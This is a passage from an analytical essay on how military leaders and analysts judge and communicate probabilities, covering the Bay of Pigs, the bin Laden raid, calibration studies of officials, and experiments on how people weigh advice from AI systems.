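*Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard case study (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), helps explain the mild wording. It reports that Gray's committee was somewhat pessimistic but that the Chiefs muted its doubts in their final report, because they regarded the operation as the CIA's and thought it improper to volunteer opinions. If asked for a percentage, the Chiefs might have revealed those doubts, or they might have given a figure that understated them.

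Officials also meant different things by success. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, a CIA briefing in January described one outcome as very likely, while Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the agency, gave good odds for a much larger one.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CIA briefing, 30 January | "Very high" | Holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government |
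| Joint Chiefs, 3 February | Favourable | Initial military success |
| Joint Chiefs, annex to the same memorandum | "Fair" | Holding the beachhead long enough to set up a government and set off uprisings |
| Joint Chiefs, main conclusion | "Fair" | "Ultimate success" |
| Bissell | "Good" | Overthrowing Castro, or at least causing a damaging civil war |

The CIA and the Joint Chiefs gave quite different odds for nearly the same outcome, holding the beachhead until a government could arrive. The Chiefs also used the same word for this outcome and for overthrowing Castro, which was harder. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and listed how much popular support there would be among the unknowns.

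The State Department's later *Summary of Print Volume X* treats the phrase as a conditional estimate that the plan had a fair chance if significant local support developed within the first two days. Suppose "fair" meant a 30% chance with that support, the support had a 50% chance of developing, and the plan could not succeed without it. The overall chance would then be 15%.

By April the estimate was also out of date. Three officers inspected the exiles' training camp in late February and, according to Bates and Rosenbloom, put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. The officers added that the attack would fail without surprise. Together, these judgments imply at most a 15% chance of success, yet in their next report the Chiefs still expected initial success.

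In March Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing site. The CIA offered three, and the Chiefs judged the Bay of Pigs the best but still preferred Trinidad. Senior civilians seem to have overlooked that preference and taken the ranking as approval of the Bay of Pigs. The change also removed the plan's fallback, which was for defeated exiles to join guerrillas in the mountains near Trinidad. The Bay of Pigs lay among swamps, eighty miles from those mountains.

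Kennedy had counted on that fallback. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, took notes at a lunch with him on 16 May. The notes are in the same collection as Bowles (1961), *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Bowles to President Kennedy*. Kennedy said the chance of some success had seemed fairly good, because exiles who could not hold the beachhead could become guerrillas. He called this probably the biggest error. He also thought the Chiefs could have said more forcefully that the landing would fail without control of the air. Kennedy had cancelled the air strikes planned for the day of the landing, 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days.

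An explicit 30% might not have stopped the invasion. At those odds, going ahead makes sense only if the benefit of success is more than 2.3 times the harm of failure, counting cancellation as zero. McNamara thought the plan unlikely to work but still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get to overthrow Castro. Kennedy also saw a risk in cancelling, since the exiles might return to the United States and complain that it had abandoned them. That risk lowered the chance of success he needed to justify going ahead, and so did the supposed guerrilla option, which made failure seem less harmful. The vague phrase was a defect, but the mistake about the fallback probably did more harm, and a percentage attached to the Trinidad plan would not have corrected it.

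### Even odds on bin Laden

In the spring of 2011, US intelligence was watching a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a tall man lived and never went out. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of a meeting at which Obama's advisers estimated the chance that the man was Osama bin Laden. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to favour about 80%, but some gave 40% or even 30%. The lowest figure came from a "red team", a group of analysts told to argue against the evidence.

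Obama said that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and described the odds that bin Laden was in the compound as 50–50. He ordered the raid anyway, and US forces found and killed bin Laden there.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that 50% was too low. If Obama had no reason to prefer one adviser to another, he should have averaged their estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which gives 69%. The average is 66% if the lowest estimate was 30%, and 78% without the red team, whose deliberately sceptical estimate they think deserved less weight. Obama may have been leaning towards caution or fallen back on 50–50, as people often do when a question is complicated.

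An average is the right summary only if the advisers are judging the same evidence. Morell said they were, and attributed their differences to past experience. His own experience included the mistaken belief in 2002–03 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Friedman and Zeckhauser give a contrasting example of two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40%. The average of their estimates is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a figure above 40%. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

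In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay rejects the premise that Obama misjudged a probability. He argues that by "50-50" Obama was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not giving a figure of 0.5. That reading fits Obama's later complaint that the percentages "disguised uncertainty". But Obama also told his advisers that he could not assume any greater certainty than a coin flip, which sounds like a limit on the odds he was willing to use. A short remark in a meeting is not enough evidence to tell which he meant.

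For this decision it may not have mattered, since if a 50% chance was enough to justify the raid, 69% was too.

Obama also had to decide whether to wait for more intelligence, at the risk that bin Laden would discover the surveillance and flee. The spread of estimates didn't help him make that choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts give one probability and then describe how far it might move within a set time, which they call its responsiveness. They illustrate this with three hypothetical forecasts for the coming month, each starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound.

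The table adds a value for waiting, on the assumption that finding bin Laden scores 1 point, raiding the wrong house loses 1 point, and the president raids only if the updated chance is above 50%. Raiding immediately would then be worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40.

| Possible estimates a month later | Value of waiting | Gain over raiding now |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely | 0.40 | 0 |
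| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

A 70% estimate could justify either an immediate raid or a month's delay, depending on what the intelligence agencies expected to learn and the risk of losing the target.

The advisers' percentages were estimates of whether bin Laden was in the compound, not of whether a raid would work. If the chance that he was there was 69% and a raid on the right house had, for illustration, an 85% chance of success, the chance of getting him was about 59%. The published debate contains many estimates of the first probability but no comparable set for the second. Obama knew that a raid could fail, since an earlier attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran had ended in fiasco. During the Abbottabad raid, one of the helicopters crash-landed at the compound.

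### Judging the decisions by their results

Eisenhower's decision now looks brave, Kennedy's foolish and Obama's bold, in large part because of what happened afterwards. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and monetary gambles. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good.

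The first of those experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people and found the same bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Neither study involved commanders or historians, but there is little reason to think that knowing how a war ended makes people judge its decisions more fairly.

On the illustrative figures for Abbottabad, the raid had about a 40% chance of failing. Failure would not have made the decision to launch it worse. Finding bin Laden did not show that the debate beforehand was sound or that the 95% estimate was the best one, since an overconfident analyst could have been right this once.

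The choice of cases is also a problem. People study the Bay of Pigs because it failed, and then notice the vague wording. But if staffs used vague words before 80% of all operations, about 80% of the failures would feature them even if the wording made no difference. Showing that vague wording did harm would require a comparison with successful operations that began with equally vague estimates, or experiments that vary only the wording.

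Much of the evidence also comes from people with reputations to protect. A CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's *War and Chance* under the pen name Charles Heard notes that policymakers remember their own history flatteringly, which weakens presidents' complaints as evidence of bad advice. Kennedy's complaint that the Chiefs had "just sat there nodding" could easily be a flattering memory of this kind, and so could Gray's recollection that he had meant to sound a warning.

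Heard accepts that a president who asks for percentages should be ready to use them, or have someone present who is. He objects that Friedman leaves out the political side of policymaking, in which estimates inform leaders' decisions without determining them. The D-Day decision supports his objection, because Eisenhower had to weigh the landing on an entire beach against a forecast that covered only the airborne troops. High casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War did not stop that operation either, though they helped to change its plan.

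Leaders can most easily defend discounting a probability when they can name what the forecaster left out or got wrong. Eisenhower could point to Utah Beach and the earlier drops. The only recorded explanation for Obama's move from roughly 69% to 50%, if he made one, is the disagreement among his advisers, and disagreement alone is as good a reason to raise an estimate as to lower it. Friedman and Zeckhauser advise putting caution into the value placed on a failed raid and leaving the probability alone. A president who lowers the odds because failure would be terrible counts that danger twice if he also demands better odds for the same reason.

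## How well officers and analysts judge probabilities

Kennedy's generals and Obama's advisers left too few estimates to show how well such people usually judge probabilities. Researchers have since scored tens of thousands of judgments by officers, civilian officials and intelligence analysts. The results are relevant to AI advisers because anyone who receives a machine's estimate will compare it with their own.

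### A survey of 1,894 officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* contains the largest public collection of probability judgments by officers and analysts. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 people from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military schools, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. About 73% were on active military duty, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each person read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true, which produced 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

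Statements that participants rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, with an answer of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared the participants with online workers who took the same survey as a War College class, and with volunteers who forecast world events in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament.

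| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online workers | True for Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. About 16% did worse than would be expected from picking probabilities at random. The officials did have useful knowledge, since the statements they rated higher were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled its benefit, as it did for the earlier adviser that rated promising operations at 95% and doubtful ones at 70%. Friedman calculates that 96% of participants would have scored better by being less certain about every judgment.

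The survey's main limit is that it measured quick intuitions. Participants had no colleagues to consult and no time for research, and no decision depended on their answers. About 96% of the judgments were about facts, such as which of two groups had killed more people, rather than future events. The 2,500 or so forecasts showed even more overconfidence, but those questions may simply have been harder. Friedman argues that intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis, and a commander under time pressure may have little else to rely on. That is a good reason to take the finding of overconfidence seriously, especially since all nineteen groups he surveyed were overconfident. But the survey doesn't show that a staff's carefully considered estimates of 90% would be right only 57% of the time.

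### Asking the question both ways

The participants also leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. In one experiment, for example, Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

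People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with what they read. Either habit would affect planning, where the usual question is whether the plan will succeed. A staff could check for this effect by asking half its officers for the chance of success and the other half for the chance of failure. If the averages were 75% and 35%, they would add up to 110%, which would suggest that the wording had raised both figures. Subtracting five points from each would give 70% and 30%, but would not remove errors that both groups share.

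Very short training reduces overconfidence, at least for a while. Before the survey began, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen participants a page or so explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a chart comparing those groups' estimates with the truth. Participants spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 participants who did not receive it.

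Nearly all of this improvement (91%) came from participants making more cautious estimates rather than getting better at telling true statements from false ones. The average distance between an estimate and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23. Their new average score was still worse than the score for always answering 50%. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because each person took only one survey. Longer courses, including an hour of online training in the Good Judgment Project and a set of six videos for intelligence analysts, have also improved accuracy.

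### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts gave a probability for each clear forecast in the internal version of a report and removed the numbers before the report went to readers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the forecast events had happened.

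The analysts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. In Murphy's decomposition, that is 0.016 for reliability, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty. The analysts could not have achieved this score by always forecasting the base rate, which would have given a worse score of 0.240. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

The remaining error was mostly underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes removed most of it by moving the forecasts further from 50%, changing 60% to 75%, 75% to 90%, and 25% to 10%. This reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence in most intelligence work, but it can still mislead. A commander who needs an 80% chance of success would hold off if the forecast was 75%, even if such forecasts came true 90% of the time.

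Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the numbered forecasts out of the main analysis because their wording was too loose for a clear verdict. Including them with partial marks raised the Brier score only to 0.090. They later examined a larger set in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, where 2,013 forecasts expressed in words were clear enough to score. These were also well calibrated but underconfident, and the results did not support the idea that the analysts had simply faced easy topics.

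US intelligence has a more mixed record. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the decade. For the more confident predictions, the table gives the counts from Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

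| Stated probability | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

Across all the stated probabilities, the appendix's counts give a Brier score of about 0.38 for 1957–58, far worse than always saying 50%, and about 0.12 for 1960–66. Most of the early errors were predictions that a country would seek the bomb when it did not, a pattern that resembles the lean towards "true" in Friedman's survey. Analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly, with twenty judgments each for West Germany and Japan, so the judgments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

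Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 more recent US forecasts from 41 intelligence reports that expressed likelihood in words. Five experienced analysts read the reports and stated the probability that each forecast seemed to imply. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises their result as overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. Of 24 events that the reports appeared to rate at around 70%, only eight happened. Some of this error may come from the readers, whose own opinions could have affected their interpretation. The scores therefore measure the forecasts as readers understood them, which is how a policymaker would have received them.

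### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the difference, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Friedman's participants judged statements about many areas of world affairs, whereas the Canadian analysts specialised in a region and often had years of experience there. The online workers who took the War College survey were about as overconfident as the officers, which also suggests that the kind of question matters more than the profession of the person answering. But difficulty can't explain everything, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual pattern.

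Canadian analysts also discussed each forecast with a manager, who had the final say, and often with colleagues and outside experts, whereas survey participants answered alone. Yet review alone offers little protection against overconfidence. The US proliferation judgments appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, reports that combine the views of the country's intelligence agencies. About twenty specialists would work on a draft, which then went to a board of senior officials and to the agency heads for approval. The estimates of 1957–58 were still badly overconfident. The Canadian managers had the advantage of reviewing explicit numbers, which are easier to challenge than phrases, but no study isolates the effect of that practice.

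Miller attributes the US improvement to learning from early failures, and he tests several other explanations in an appendix. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, before President Kennedy took office and gave proliferation a higher priority. New spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than the ones for which estimates improved. The share of judgments too vague to score did not grow, so analysts did not protect their record by becoming vaguer. Learning is the most plausible explanation left, although these tests cannot prove it.

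Intelligence analysts also have different incentives from survey participants, who lose nothing by claiming to be 95% sure. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that this encourages caution. They found greater underconfidence on subjects that mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation.

A planning staff has different incentives from intelligence analysts, because it judges its own work when it estimates a plan's chance of success, while analysts forecast what other people will do. Mandel and Barnes draw a similar contrast between analysts and doctors, who may be overconfident but are unlikely to question their forecasts if their patients recover. A staff that has spent three days planning a river crossing is probably more like the doctor than the analyst. None of these studies scored officers' estimates for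 operations they had planned themselves, so it is unknown how overconfident those estimates are.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Every group in Friedman's survey told him they had never before received numerical feedback on their judgment.

### What "serious possibility" meant

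Scoring is harder still when forecasters use words, as the Joint Chiefs did with their "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs. Ten years earlier, a National Intelligence Estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved it, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

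Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned numerical probabilities to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a false precision. Kent dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate, but intelligence agencies later adopted similar official scales.

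In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark put Kent's question to 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within ten points of the most common answer.

| Expression | Most common reading, analysts | Most common reading, policy officials | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officials within 10 points |
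|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| Good chance | 70% | 70% | 81% | 81% |
| Might | 50% | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |

Respondents took "serious possibility" to mean anything from about 25% to 95%. Policy officials tended to assign lower odds to phrases than the analysts did, though not to "serious possibility". The survey was informal, and respondents saw most phrases without context, but Wark found similar meanings when he put some of them in sentences.

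Wark gives "probably" a range of 60% to 80%, so two officers can agree on the word in his sense and still have different probabilities in mind. If an attack is worthwhile only above 70%, they could weigh gains and losses identically and reach opposite decisions. Readers can also disagree about the meaning when they have a whole report. In Stastny and Lehner's study, at least two analysts gave readings on each of 83 questions, and on 22 of those the readings differed by 50 percentage points or more.

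### How numbers affect the decision to act

Numbers would remove this ambiguity, but critics fear they would give estimates a false rigour, which could also make leaders too bold. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials. At the National War College, 208 of them read about three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of aid to another country's security forces. Some saw every probability in words, and the rest saw matching percentages. In one version of the rescue, for instance, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the suspected site or had a 65% chance of being there. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

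Each proposal had pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions. The other 199 officials, at the US Air Force's Air University, saw only the neutral version of the hostage rescue. A large group of online workers took the full War College version. The table shows how much support for acting changed when percentages replaced words.

| Group | Neutral hostage rescue | All proposals and versions |
|---|---|---|
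| War College | −0.92 | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Air University | −0.81 | Saw only the hostage rescue |
| Online workers | −0.98 | −0.45 |

At Air University, average support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. These results are strong evidence against the fear that numbers make leaders bolder. Percentages did not consistently increase support in any group, even when the odds were good. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is narrower. That effect is well supported for one hostage rescue with middling odds, where three separate groups reacted almost identically, but the War College officers showed no overall change across the three proposals.

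The reason for the caution is also uncertain. Percentages may prompt people to think about how a plan could fail, or readers may take "likely" to mean more than 65%, so that the percentage gave them a lower chance than the word did. The most common reading of "likely" in Wark's survey was 70%, so the second explanation could account for some of the effect, though a five-point difference seems too small to account for all of it. Confusion is a less probable cause, because participants who saw numbers felt no less confident in their decisions. Caution is not always right, either, since hostages can die while a government waits for better information.

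In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues found that people who made their own estimates were more overconfident when they used percentages than when they used words, particularly if their judgment was poor to begin with. The War College officials and another group of online workers answered 35 questions about world affairs, either in percentages or with one of seven phrases. To compare the two fairly, the researchers gave each phrase the average percentage that matched it on that question and rounded the numerical answers to the same averages. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who is fairly sure starts from 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers anything from about 80%.

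Expressing probabilities in words does not eliminate overconfidence. In Friedman's larger survey, statements that officials called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. A staff that asks for percentages may get slightly worse estimates, but it can score and correct them later much more easily than it could phrases.

### Comparing an adviser's figure with one's own

When an officer doubts an AI adviser's figure, it is usually because the figure conflicts with his own estimate. If that estimate is too certain, he will give a sound warning too little weight, even if he reasons correctly from there. Suppose a commander thinks an attack has a 95% chance of success and will go ahead at anything above 80%. The adviser then issues a type of warning that has in the past appeared four times as often before failures as before successes. By Bayes' rule, the commander's estimate should drop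 from 95% to about 83%, so he attacks. But if operations he rated at 95% had succeeded only 80% of the time, he should have started from 80%. The same warning would then lower his estimate to 50%, and he should not attack.

The calculation assumes that the warning contains information the commander had not already considered. This assumption also matters when the commander and adviser agree. If both say 90% because they rely on the same optimistic report about the enemy, the adviser's estimate adds almost no information, although it will feel like confirmation.

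How far people should adjust their own estimates depends on their record. For people without a record, Friedman advises treating an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, and treating other people's advice the same way. That is a reasonable default for an officer's first impression of a plan. But it would have made the Canadian analysts' good forecasts much worse, because those forecasts needed to move in the opposite direction. It could also make a well-calibrated AI adviser's estimates less accurate.

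To find out which correction it needs, a staff can have officers write down their own probabilities before they see the adviser's, then score both against the same outcomes. Those outcomes will accumulate slowly during operations. A quiz on military facts gives results much sooner. Friedman needed only about twenty minutes to process each group's answers and prepare individual feedback. Such a quiz would show an officer whether he tends to be too certain, but not how far to lower his estimate for a particular attack.

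## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

An officer who has written down his own estimate must decide what to do when the machine disagrees. To study this decision, researchers ask participants a question, show them advice from a person or a machine, and let them keep or change their answer. Because the researchers control the advice and know the right answer, they can count how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice, which is a form of automation bias. They can also count how often people keep a wrong answer after right advice, which may be a sign of algorithm aversion.

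### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a short guide to aircraft features to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft obscured and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser then offered its own identification. The researchers introduced the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still under way.

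Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. The table shows how the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with these measures.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
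| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this rise and fall as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more recognise its limits.

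The right-hand end of the curve is based on data from few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions fully right. On the combined index, three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86. The fall to 16% therefore depends a good deal on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

A larger problem is that the main measure, switching, is not the same as automation bias. It counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers chose at random whether to give right or wrong advice, so it was right in only about half the rounds, however well tested they said the adviser was. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing neither gains nor loses by following advice that is right half the time, so it is unclear whether a switching rate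 of 25% is too high or one of 16% is right.

A more informative additional analysis covers only people who did badly in practice, and only those switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share of these switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, which matters more to a headquarters than how often they follow advice.

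### Cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

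| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the third and fourth rows are shares of all the rounds in the second row, including rounds with the opposite kind of advice, so they understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it. The last row corrects for this and for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

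Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were about equally averse to the algorithm, and that both rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The counts do not support this well. If the advice was correct in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 in which the cadet did not switch answers would be 89% of those rounds. Cadets probably did not reject that much of the good advice that contradicted them. The count more likely includes many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

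A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. They would have needed to switch in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, and they failed to do so in about 30, or half. The same calculation for the public gives a failure rate of about 80%. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the first answers, which may have been higher or lower than in practice. But they show that two groups with nearly identical figures, 44% and 45%, can differ greatly in how often they fail to follow correct advice that contradicts their first answers.

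The cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. Counting human and AI advisers together, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6% when they were told it had not. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper puts overall switching at about twice these levels, so the contrast is more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues call the two descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but both covered only the adviser's history, without giving a probability or any other indication of how certain it was about a particular aircraft.

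The cadets were sensible to respond to the description, but doing so could not have made them more accurate, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. In a real headquarters, a label such as "extensively tested" would influence well-trained officers in the same way however good or bad the testing was.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with. They also answered in 2025, whereas the public had answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The cadets volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. In the statistical model, being a cadet predicted resistance to wrong advice, but background in AI, trust in AI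 and practice scores did not. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' resistance, people with more background in AI would probably have resisted wrong advice better than others in their own group.

### Israeli personnel and a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is the largest experimental study of serving personnel. It tested how a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military had used in targeting affected 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The project page for the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants receive intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts and assess it.

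The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause much collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at Haifa and one of the investigators, describes what is evidently the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, and that there was no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

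The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. But comparing two sources shows only which one people trust more. Suppose half of each source's proposed strikes deserved approval, and personnel approved 80% of the human analysts' proposals and 70% of the AI's. They would appear averse to the algorithm while still approving many AI proposals that they should have rejected. To detect such over-reliance, researchers need to include proposals they know are wrong and count how many personnel approve, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft.

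It may also be reasonable for officers to be more cautious about an AI than about human analysts when civilians are at risk, since they may understand less about how a program reached its conclusion than about how a colleague did. This caution counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI's information was at least as reliable as the analysts', which personnel would find hard to judge with a new system.

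According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. A gap can close because people approve more of the AI's proposals or fewer of the analysts', and neither change by itself would mean better decisions. Explanations improve decisions only if they make people more likely to approve sound proposals and less likely to approve unsound ones.

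Explanations that are too simple or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review found that designs that push users to check the output themselves did better. For a plan with a stated 80% chance of success, a useful explanation might be that the figure assumes the enemy reserve is still twenty kilometres away, because the staff can send someone to look. A fluent paragraph about the plan's strengths would give them nothing to check and might make the 80% more persuasive.

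### When the AI misstates its confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's stated confidence, whereas the military experiments described so far varied who gave the advice and what people knew about the source. Participants looked at a photograph of a city and chose its location from three options. An AI then suggested an answer and gave its confidence as a percentage, and the participants made a final choice.

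The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. In the first experiment, the percentages people saw averaged 70% for 42 people, 60% for another 42, and 80% for the remaining 42.

| AI's average stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Participants who judged its calibration correctly | Rate of adopting its advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
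| 70% | 70% | (not compared) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of having it. Compared with people who used the well-calibrated version, those who used the overconfident version followed wrong advice more often, by 13 percentage points, and those who used the underconfident version rejected right advice more often, by 10. All three versions were equally accurate, so a developer who reported only that the system was right 70% of the time would have missed the difference.

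Most participants thought the AI's confidence was about right even when it was miscalibrated. They chose from three descriptions (too confident, not confident enough, or about right) and identified the miscalibrated versions less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. They also had little chance of noticing the error, since in the first experiment they were not told which answers were correct. Even with full feedback, the formula in the section on theory implies that it takes about 137 outcomes to detect reliably that an adviser claiming 80% is right only 70% of the time. A commander is therefore unlikely to notice such an error through experience alone.

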